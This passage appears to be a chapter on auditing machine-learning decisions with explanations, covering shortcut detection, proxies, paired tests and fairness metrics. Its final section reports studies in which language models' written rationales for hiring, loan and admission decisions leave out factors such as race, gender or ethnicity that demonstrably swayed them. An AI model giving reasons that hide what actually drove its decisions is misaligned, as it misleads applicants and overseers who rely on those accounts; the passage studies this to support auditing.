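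The study tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heatmaps. TCAV measured how much the model's output depended on a concept the user had to name in advance, such as a hospital tag. Influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the researchers gave the faulty models images with the tag, the heatmaps marked it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. They also highlighted the tag for clean models that did not use it. In the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the clean one, so an auditor could not have told the two apart. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it can test only for things the auditor has thought of.

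An auditor who doesn't suspect the shortcut may look only at images without the tag. On these, the heatmaps from faulty and clean models had a similarity of just 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, so the shortcut left some trace. But the auditor would need a clean model for comparison and would hardly ever have one.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. The median answers were as follows.

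| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more hesitant about the faulty model, but a median of 3 would not stop a hospital from using it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people also failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

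In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the false alarms. They trained networks to tell images of cats from images of dogs. Depending on the training set, a watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Five attribution methods gave watermarked areas about twice the average importance, regardless of the training set. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter. Whether the watermark had been useful or irrelevant in training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in its importance. An accuracy test did expose the shortcut. The AUC of the networks that had learned it fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

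These results are about images, where an object can receive attribution just because it is bright or sharp-edged. Tables of loan data have no such objects, and an input with no weight in the loan formula would get an attribution of zero. SHAP may therefore still be able to find a shortcut in a credit model.

Other experiments have had better results, even with images and sound. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, nearly half the participants had already thought of snow, and all 27 saw the same photographs twice.

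In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers looked at the five images that most strongly activated one internal feature of a network, with heatmaps, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They judged that 160 of 1,160 features were not, although no one had told them which shortcuts to expect. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) extended the work to 5,000 features, of which people judged 630 to be spurious. The workers answered a direct question about each feature, so they had more help than an auditor who has only heatmaps. *Salient ImageNet* warns that the method may miss cues with no fixed place in the image, such as gender or race.

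Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automated the grouping step. They extracted the audio segments that explained a classifier's decisions, had language models describe them, and looked for recurring descriptions. This reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as laughter as a cue for applause. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings, and explanations located them with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave an added cough some weight. The researchers took this to mean that the cough slightly affected that model's scores, which is plausible because its training data probably contained very few coughs.

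*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts. The successes above mostly involve something a person can see or hear and name. An auditor who looks at many explanations together can reasonably expect to find a hospital tag, but not a slight difference in image processing.

### Relations that run the wrong way

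*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was effective enough that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

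The project's researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model reproduced the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Because the terms are separate, an expert can delete or redraw a faulty one.

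The sign of a feature attribution can reveal that a model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk. A counterfactual can also reveal this by showing that the same patient without asthma would have been classified as high risk. A reason code cannot, because it names an input without giving a direction. The auditor can confirm that the model contains this relation by rerunning it with asthma switched off. Whether the relation is wrong for the decision at hand is a medical question, so the auditor needs someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma patients.

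### Cases unlike the training data

The same model had an odd curve for heart rate. The records listed a rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients, and Caruana and colleagues found no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for any normal rate. If another hospital sent the model a true reading of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's data, but the attribution for heart rate could still look ordinary.

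Explanations are weak at revealing this kind of fault. Clark and colleagues' methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without one, but they also highlighted it in networks trained with it. Comparing each input, and common combinations of inputs, with the training data works better. A readable curve helps if it comes with a chart of how many cases each part is based on.

### Why accuracy remains the measure

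Sensible explanations do not show that a model is accurate. If the lender doubled the weight on the debt ratio by mistake, the explanations would still mention debt, income and credit history, but the lender would refuse many people who would have repaid. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Jude, 2020) summarises a study in which even data scientists tended to trust SHAP and a readable additive model too much when using them.

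A model can have odd reasons for its predictions and still be right. Caruana (2022) points out that the pneumonia model suits a health insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

To measure a model's accuracy, an auditor has to run it on cases the developer kept out of training. These cases often come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that they then tend to contain the same shortcuts, so the measured accuracy is too high. Cases from another hospital or a later year are a better test, with every input limited to what the decision-maker knew at the time. Even these would not have exposed the asthma problem if the other hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. People found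 that problem by reading the model and applying medical knowledge.

Overall accuracy can also hide a fault that affects one group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the cut-off for their readable heart attack model so that it would detect about 85 per cent of past heart attacks. It detected 89.0 per cent of men's but only 75.4 per cent of women's. They removed the terms involving sex and adjusted the model's starting score for each sex, which reduced the gap to about one percentage point. The model then wrongly flagged 34 per cent of people who had not had a heart attack, up from 32 per cent.

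## Using explanations to find discrimination

An explanation of one refusal cannot show disparate impact, because a worse outcome for one group is visible only across many decisions. An auditor therefore starts by counting outcomes. Suppose the lender in the loan example has decided 8,000 applications, 3,000 of them from the ethnic group concentrated in district D.

| Applicants | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
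|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 5,000 | 3,500 | 70% |

The group's approval rate is 71 per cent of everyone else's. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators treat a figure below 80 per cent as a warning sign. They wrote the rule for hiring, but a gap this size would worry a lending auditor too.

The counts do not reveal what caused the gap. Explanations can help with that in four steps:

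1. Check whether a protected attribute or a proxy for one carries weight in the model.
2. Run paired tests, which means running the same case twice with one detail changed and counting how often the decision changes.
3. Compare attributions and reasons between groups.
4. Send individual decisions that turned on a suspect input to a human reviewer.

### Zero weight on a protected attribute

The loan formula has no term for ethnicity. If the lender added one with a weight of zero, standard SHAP would give it an attribution of zero for every applicant, and changing an applicant's ethnicity would never change the decision. The approval rates would still be 50 and 70 per cent.

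The gap comes from where people live. The lender approves 25 per cent of applicants from either group in D and 75 per cent elsewhere. Half of the group lives in D, compared with a tenth of everyone else, which produces the two overall rates.

To find proxies, an auditor who knows the applicants' ethnicity can check how well each input predicts it. In D, 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants (75 per cent) belong to the group, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere. Training a model to predict ethnicity from all the inputs together is also worthwhile, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one.

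The version of SHAP that fills in missing values only from similar people can give ethnicity an attribution even though the formula does not use it. Being in the group raises the chance of living in D from 25 to 50 per cent, and this version splits the resulting effect between ethnicity and district. If the other inputs are independent of both, every member of the group gets −0.05 for ethnicity and everyone else gets +0.03. This is useful for finding proxies but misleading for someone who wants to know whether the formula uses ethnicity.

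Even this version can miss a dependence. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proved that in a weighted sum of independent inputs, zero attribution on the protected attribute guarantees equal outcomes. They also gave a counterexample with dependent inputs. The first input is −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and the protected attribute is its square, so it is 1 or 4. The model uses only the first input. Both versions of SHAP give the protected attribute zero for everyone, because the first input averages zero among people with a 1 and among people with a 4. But if the score is the first input and the pass mark is 1.5, half the people with a 4 pass and nobody with a 1 does.

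### Paired tests

Suppose another lender's model does receive the applicant's sex. An auditor takes 1,000 past applications and enters each one twice, first as a man's and then as a woman's, with everything else the same.

| | Approved as a woman | Refused as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a man | 500 | 60 |
| Refused as a man | 30 | 410 |

The decision is the same both times in 910 pairs, so McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If the model did not favour either sex, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The expected split would be 45 to 45, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. The actual count of 60 is 15 more than expected, or 3.16 standard deviations. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic, which is easier to calculate as (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests, so p is about 0.002.

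Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had treated the same results as coming from 1,000 unrelated men and 1,000 unrelated women, the approval rates of 56 and 53 per cent would have given a p-value of about 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The result shows that marking an application as a man's raises its chance of approval, by 3 percentage points in this sample and probably by 1 to 5 points among similar applications. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor can say without statistics that sex decided each of the 90 cases. The p-value helps the auditor judge whether the advantage for men would also appear in other applications. If the output varies from run to run, as it can with language models, any one change may be random, so the auditor should also submit identical pairs to see how often the decision changes when the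 input does not.

The gap between men's and women's real approval rates includes the effects of differences in income, debts and credit history, which the 3 points exclude. The 3 points also depend on the sample, and many more decisions would have changed if the auditor had picked 1,000 borderline applications. A statistic of zero would not rule out discrimination, since a split of 45 to 45 gives zero even though sex decided 90 cases. The auditor should therefore report both counts.

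A paired test covers only the detail the auditor changes. A test of ethnicity would find nothing on the loan formula, so the auditor should also test the proxy, district. Changing the addresses of all 2,000 applicants in D to ones elsewhere adds 0.40 to each score. Suppose this turns 600 refusals into approvals, 450 of them in the group. The group's approval rate rises to 65 per cent and everyone else's to 73 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 and the ratio of the two rates rises to 89 per cent. The district term accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and the rest comes from other inputs, such as income. The lender may still have had a good reason for the term, and the auditor would need repayment records from D to check.

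### Comparing attributions and reasons between groups

The lender refused 1,500 people in the group and 1,500 others. Of those refused, 75 per cent of the group lived in district D, compared with 25 per cent of the others. If the refusal notices listed the district whenever it counted against an applicant, an auditor could find this difference by counting the listed reasons, without access to the model.

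Attributions allow a finer comparison. Mougan and colleagues say that a model treats groups equally if its attributions are statistically independent of group membership, a definition that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats. To test for this, they train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If its AUC on new cases is close to 0.5, the attributions carry no usable information about the group. In the loan example, the district's attribution is −0.30 for people in D and +0.10 for everyone else. That difference alone is enough for an AUC of 0.70. The auditor can then examine the second model to see which inputs revealed the group.

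This standard is stricter than equal outcomes. Attributions add up to the score, so if they do not depend on the group, the score does not either. But two groups can have the same scores with different attributions. For example, one group could lose points on debt and gain the same number on income, while the other does the opposite.

"Equal treatment" is a questionable name for this test. The loan formula applies the same weights to everyone, yet it would fail even if the groups differed only in income. Almost any credit model would fail, so a failure is best used to identify inputs to investigate. The comparison also requires explanations to be equally accurate for both groups, and Mhasawade and colleagues showed that this is not guaranteed.

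In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations reflect known gaps in outcomes. They trained random forests on three sets of US census data to predict whether people had high incomes, with sex and race among the inputs. They used LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, to explain 50 or 100 cases per group and outcome. The table shows how much more often the models predicted a high income for men than for women, and how much the average attribution for sex differed between men and women who got that prediction.

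| Data | Gap in predictions | Gap after removing sex | LIME difference | SHAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 16.5 points | 15.2 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 points | 6.4 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 points | 12.9 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |

LIME's differences put the three datasets in the same order as the gap in predictions. SHAP's differences instead match how much the gap shrank when the researchers removed sex and retrained the model. It shrank by 1.3 points on the 1994 data, where SHAP gave sex very little weight, and by 12.7 points in Louisiana, where SHAP gave it the most. With three datasets, either match could be a coincidence. But an auditor who had only SHAP's figure for 1994 might have concluded that the model hardly disadvantaged women, even though it had the second-largest gap.

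That gap persisted because other inputs acted as proxies for sex. After the researchers removed sex, SHAP gave more weight to marital status and to an input called "relationship", whose values include husband and wife. Removing race from the 1994 model slightly widened the racial gap, from 9.9 to 10.2 points.

How an auditor averages attributions also matters. When Papanikou and colleagues ignored the signs, sex seemed to matter about equally for men and women in the 1994 data. With the signs included, it raised men's scores and lowered women's. The counterfactuals also showed a disadvantage, since women and Black people with an unfavourable prediction needed larger changes to reverse it in all three datasets.

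Every model in that study had a gap, so the study cannot show how often explanations suggest bias in a model that has none. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, included a balanced model among the five networks they trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training photographs ranged from only male doctors and female nurses to the reverse. They counted a heatmap as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, the hair or headwear typical of one gender. Of 200 heatmaps, 19 per cent met this standard for the network trained on only male doctors and female nurses, and 16 per cent did for the balanced network. Yet the gap in accuracy between subgroups was 19.4 points for the first network and 2.0 for the second. Counting suspicious explanations was therefore a poor measure of a network's bias.

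Many auditors also use partial dependence plots. To draw one for age, the auditor sets everyone's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, repeats this for every other age and joins the averages into a curve. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) uses a simulation with 2,000 job seekers to show how this can fail. The chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. If the two groups are the same size and the slopes are equal and opposite, the curve for age is flat, although age matters for everyone. Separate curves for each gender show the two opposite trends.

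Partial dependence plots also can only show inputs that the model receives, so a model that uses only work experience has no curve for gender, even if past discrimination gave women less experience. The data behind a plot can be unrepresentative too. In Hansen and Loftus's simulation, 63 per cent of one gender applied for jobs and 23 per cent of the other, so a plot based on applicants did not describe job seekers in general. Hansen and Loftus question every explanation method that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. Their simulation supports their doubts about partial dependence plots, but they left SHAP and LIME to later work.

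### How many queries explanations can save

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or limit how many they make. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how far explanations reduce the number of queries needed to tell whether changing a given input ever changes the decision. They call two cases that differ only in that input but get different decisions a responsive pair, and finding one is enough to show that the input can change the decision.

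Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If one pair in 100 is responsive, testing 299 pairs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If responsive pairs are half as common, the auditor needs to test about twice as many for the same chance.

If the model is a weighted sum with a pass mark, a single counterfactual can replace all these queries. The shortest route from a case to the pass mark changes each input in proportion to its weight, so an input with no weight does not change at all. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the nearest point at the pass mark has these values:

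| Input | Now | Nearest counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40.04 | +0.04 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 34.94 | −0.06 |
| Credit history | 3 | 3.20 | +0.20 |
| District D | 1 | 0.18 | −0.82 |

Apart from rounding, the changes are in the same proportions as the weights 0.02, −0.03, 0.10 and −0.40. One answer is therefore enough to work out the whole formula, including the district's weight, except for its scale and pass mark.

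The table also shows the weakness of this result, because the counterfactual places the applicant 18 per cent in district D, which is impossible. The proof assumes that every input can vary continuously and that the counterfactual is the closest one in straight-line distance. In practice, programs that generate counterfactuals usually change as few inputs as possible and keep to realistic values. The auditor would learn nothing about the district from a counterfactual that changed only the debt ratio. The auditor also has to know that the model is a weighted sum.

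Anchors can be much less informative. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income above 40, and the auditor asks about someone who earns 60. The anchor "income of at least 45" would show the auditor that the threshold is no higher than 45. The anchor "income of at least 60" is also true but adds almost nothing, since the auditor would already expect people with higher incomes to be approved. Yadav and colleagues proved that if every anchor is this unhelpful, the auditor needs about as many queries as someone learning the model without explanations, a number that grows with the number of inputs. But in an experiment on the 1994 income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

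For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on average it needed far fewer queries. In a tree with 552 nodes trained on the income data, the auditor found that the model used gender after an average of 9 queries, while random testing took 299. In a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit card defaults, the averages were 54 and 905. A path that includes gender shows only that the tree checked it, so a paired test should follow to confirm that gender can change a decision.

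These savings depend on truthful explanations. Yadav and colleagues suggest ways to verify them, but checking an anchor can take more queries than random testing would have needed. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that even basic consistency checks can require an extremely large number of queries when a model has many inputs. The theory also covers only whether an input ever matters, so a weight of −0.001 on the district would give the same answer as −0.40. The auditor still needs paired tests on real applications to measure the effect.

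### Auditing hiring decisions one by one

Once a proxy is found to affect decisions, someone has to choose which past decisions to reopen. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running a form of paired test on every candidate. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their proxies, sets them all to the values of an advantaged group, and scores the candidate again. The difference between the two scores is the candidate's shift. If a rejected candidate would have advanced with the second score, Barach counts the decision as harmed. A simple formula fitted to the model's scores then divides the shift among the listed inputs.

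Barach had no hiring data, so used the 1994 income data and the COMPAS data on reoffending instead. In the income data, an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. Barach trained logistic regressions with the protected attributes included. On the income data, women advanced at 7.8 per cent of the rate for men. Changing the protected attributes altered 8.0 per cent of decisions, and 0.9 per cent were harmed. When Barach sorted the decisions by the size of the shift, the top 5 per cent contained 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers picked people by group.

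Barach is right that the pass mark matters. An earlier version of the method flagged candidates when protected attributes made up a large share of their total attributions. Its AUC for finding the decisions that changed was 0.265, which is worse than guessing. In the loan example, an applicant who scores −3.00 would be refused at any address, however prominent the district is in the explanation, while an applicant in D who scores −0.05 would be approved if they lived elsewhere.

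The evaluation has serious weaknesses, however. Barach reports an AUC of 0.963 for using the size of the shift to find changed decisions, but the two scores used to calculate the shift already show which decisions changed. Reviewers could find all the harmed decisions by taking the 0.9 per cent marked as harmed, so sorting by the size of the shift makes the review less efficient.

Some of the income results also conflict with the described method. Treating a man as a man should not change his score, but men's scores fell by 7.49 points on average. Most of the decisions that changed went from advancing to rejection, although everyone was supposed to get the advantaged group's values. Age may be the cause, because Barach counts people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged. They often earn more than younger people, so treating them as younger could lower their scores. In the COMPAS data, where race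 was the only protected attribute, the average shift for white defendants was zero, as it should be.

In Barach's example of a harmed candidate, the shift was 38.1 points, but the reasons listed for it add up to only 21.5. A candidate who relied on that list to challenge the decision would have an incomplete account of what happened.

Reversing every changed decision raised women's rate of advancing from 7.8 to 44.9 per cent of men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the method treats as merit although they are correlated with sex. The result therefore depends on who decides what counts as a proxy. The lender in the loan example would have 600 refusals to review if the district counted as a proxy, and none if it did not.

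### Claims about explanations and fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and grouped their statements about explanations and fairness into seven claims.

| Explanations are said to | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Make AI fair in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a transparent model can be unfair |
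| Show whether a model meets a fairness measure | Low weight on a protected attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| Locate the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of unfairness that often goes unstated |
| Help to remove unfairness | Ignoring group differences can make predictions worse for a minority |
| Help people judge fairness | The organisation that provides the explanation can choose what to reveal |
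| Make decisions seem fairer | They can also make an unfair model seem fair |
| Let people apply their own idea of fairness | There is little evidence that people manage to do so |

The objection to the second claim has two parts. Proxies can produce unequal outcomes, as district D does, even when the protected attribute has no weight. A model may also need to use the protected attribute to make outcomes more equal. The lender could cancel the average effect of the district term by adding 0.16 points to the score of everyone in the group. SHAP values would then show that ethnicity mattered, even though the gap had shrunk. Many lawyers would call this adjustment disparate treatment, but an auditor who measured fairness by the weight on ethnicity would wrongly judge the original model's outcomes to be more equal.

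Deck and colleagues also object that many articles treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason. Their example is a college entrance test. Students with more money can pay for preparation and retake the test, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. A model can adjust for this if group membership is one of its inputs. Otherwise, it will tend to apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

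These objections are strong against using explanations to prove that a model is fair, but weaker against using them to find unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard note that explanations produced without access to a model's workings cannot reliably certify that it is fair. But if 60 people in a paired test lose a loan when the auditor changes their sex, that is evidence that the model relies on sex, even though a test in which no decisions changed would not have shown the model to be fair. Deck and colleagues themselves accept that explanations can help people consider whether a feature is legitimate, provided those people also have a view on what makes a feature legitimate.

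Some articles in the survey argue that fairness audits do not need explanations. This is correct if the only concern is whether outcomes are equal, since the 50 and 70 per cent in the loan example come from counting. Disparate treatment, however, concerns what a decision was based on. The lender also could not have learned from counting that the district term accounted for 12 of the 20 points, or which 600 refusals to reopen.

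### Changing race or sex alone

Some philosophers and social scientists reject the idea behind paired tests of race and sex. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. A common analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes, and tests for discrimination by changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same.

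Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this comparison treats sex as a trait a person could change while the rest of their life stayed the same. On their view, many of the things that sex supposedly causes are part of what it means socially to be a woman. Discrimination is wrong because it acts on that social meaning, so a comparison that removes the meaning may miss the discrimination it was meant to find.

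Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to explanations. Their example is Nora, who is refused a loan and told that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. Whether this is true can depend on what one assumes Nora would then have been like, including her neighbourhood, schooling and income. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask anyone who uses such statements to set out these assumptions.

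An auditor can reply that a paired test measures how a program behaves. If the form has a field for sex, the auditor can change it and observe what the model returns, whether or not the altered form describes a possible person. If the answer changes, the model used the field. This shows that the model relied on sex in that case, without requiring a theory of what sex is.

The objection does limit what an auditor can conclude from a test that finds little or no discrimination. In the 1994 income data, changing only the sex in a husband's record leaves a woman listed as a "husband". The model has seen hardly any such records, so its output may be arbitrary, and the word "husband" may still indicate a man. The auditor can run a second test that also changes "husband" to "wife", and report both results.

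With the loan formula, changing only applicants' ethnicity reverses no refusals, while also moving them out of district D reverses 450 refusals in the group. Which figure measures discrimination depends on whether living in D is part of what it means to belong to the group or a separate fact about the applicant. People can use the district's history to argue about this, but they cannot settle it by examining the model's outputs.

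## Auditing the reasons that language models give

A feature attribution usually takes many runs of the model, but a written rationale takes only one. The language model generates the reasons the same way it generates the decision, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons include whatever affected the decision. Reasons written after the decision cannot have influenced it. If the model writes them first, they can, but it still has access to the whole application and may respond to details it never mentions.

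An unfaithful rationale can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their address but cites their short credit history and high debts. A case handler who checked these reasons against the file would find no mistake. The role of the address would come to light only if someone submitted the same application with a different address and the model approved it.

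### Testing a rationale

The auditor runs a paired test on one factor and then checks whether the rationales cite that factor. Suppose the lender's language model assesses 1,000 applications twice, once with an address in district D and once with an address elsewhere. It approves 80 of them only with the address elsewhere and 10 only with the address in D, a difference that is statistically significant under McNemar's test. The auditor reads both rationales for each of these 90 applications. In nine of the pairs, at least one rationale gives the district as a reason.

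The explanations in the other 81 pairs are not all unfaithful, because a language model's decisions can vary from run to run. If submitting every application twice unchanged reverses 20 decisions, chance probably explains about 20 of the 90 reversals and the district about 70. If the model had named the district whenever it affected the decision, it would have done so in about 70 pairs instead of nine.

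The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as citing a factor. "The applicant lives in D" is not a reason if it appears only in a summary of the file. A model can also cite a factor that made no difference to its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models on decisions about whether to proceed with a deployment. When the researchers raised a probability stated in the case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92 to 97 per cent of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. The model may be reporting honestly, since it can consider a factor that doesn't change its decision, but these mentions are poor evidence of what determined the decision.

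*Position* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor changes the factors that the model called decisive and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. For the refused applicant, the auditor would resubmit the application with a longer credit history and lower debts. If the model still refuses, something else was holding the application back. The auditor doesn't have to guess this hidden factor in advance, but the test won't identify it. The test also requires a stated reason, which the model doesn't always give. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in which the model's reasoning gave no wrong cause for its action, but nobody could have predicted the action from the reasoning.

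### Hiring decisions that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models invited each group to interview at nearly the same rate. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

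The researchers then looked for signs of this in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the texts, but found no mention of race or gender in the assessments of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, also favoured Black and female candidates, by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not refer to race or gender in any of them. The instruction not to discriminate may have discouraged the models from mentioning these factors, but an employer would probably include such an instruction too.

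Removing the name did not solve the problem, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Race was probably behind this effect as well, although a college can signal other things. The researchers used a separate set of invented cases to locate the patterns that represented race and gender inside four open models. When they neutralised those patterns, the gaps fell below 2.5 points. An auditor can run this test only with access to the model's internal calculations.

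Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Almost any résumé offers plausible grounds for acceptance or rejection. This explanation seems reasonable and would apply equally to loans and university admissions, but they did not test it. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

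### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other factors. Their program works as follows:

1. It sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased assessor.
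2. For each factor, another language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. A third model rejects factors whose edits also change something else.
3. The program discards factors that the audited model already cites as reasons in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary rationales.
4. It submits the paired versions, starting with 200 pairs and adding more in stages, and applies McNemar's test with a correction for the number of factors.
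5. It looks at the pairs with reversed decisions and discards any factor that the rationales cite in more than 30 per cent of them. It reports the remaining factors that have a significant effect.

The 30 per cent threshold allows for mistakes by the language model that checks the rationales. The exact figure does not matter much, because the models cited most factors either often or hardly ever. In reversed pairs, only about 8 per cent of factors were cited at a rate between 20 and 40 per cent.

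Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They audited seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The program reported 52 effects, which averaged 3.4 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. The table gives six examples.

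| Factor that raised approvals | Model and task | Increase | Cited in reversed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
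| English without errors | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

The rationales in reversed pairs often interpret the same fact in opposite ways. In one pair from the religion test, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's faith, but Claude treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, because janitors rarely earn that much, but called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan when it described him as African American. Someone who read only one of these rationales would have had no reason to object.

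The citation rates are hard to interpret because the models answered each version once, with some randomness, so some decisions would have changed anyway. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many. For Gemini, the size of the effect, its p-value and the 1,290 applications imply that about 130 applicants were accepted only as women and about 75 only as men. If gender never helped a man and chance reversals were equally common in both directions, about 150 of these 205 reversals were due to chance and about 55, or 27 per cent, to gender. A model that cited gender in exactly those 55 cases would therefore have fallen below the 30 per cent threshold. Gemini's rate of 10.9 per cent suggests that it left gender out in more than half of the cases where it mattered. For ethnicity in Claude's loan decisions, the same calculation gives about 120 reversals in one direction and 30 in the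 other, so ethnicity explains about 60 per cent of them. Claude almost never cited it (1.7 per cent).

The program also found many factors that the models cited in their rationales. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one test, and the rationales cited it in every reversed pair. For QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the program discarded 124 of 152 candidate factors because the rationales cited them and 25 because they had no significant effect, which left three. Reading rationales can therefore reveal much about a model, though a factor counted as cited even if the rationales omitted it in two-thirds of the reversed pairs.

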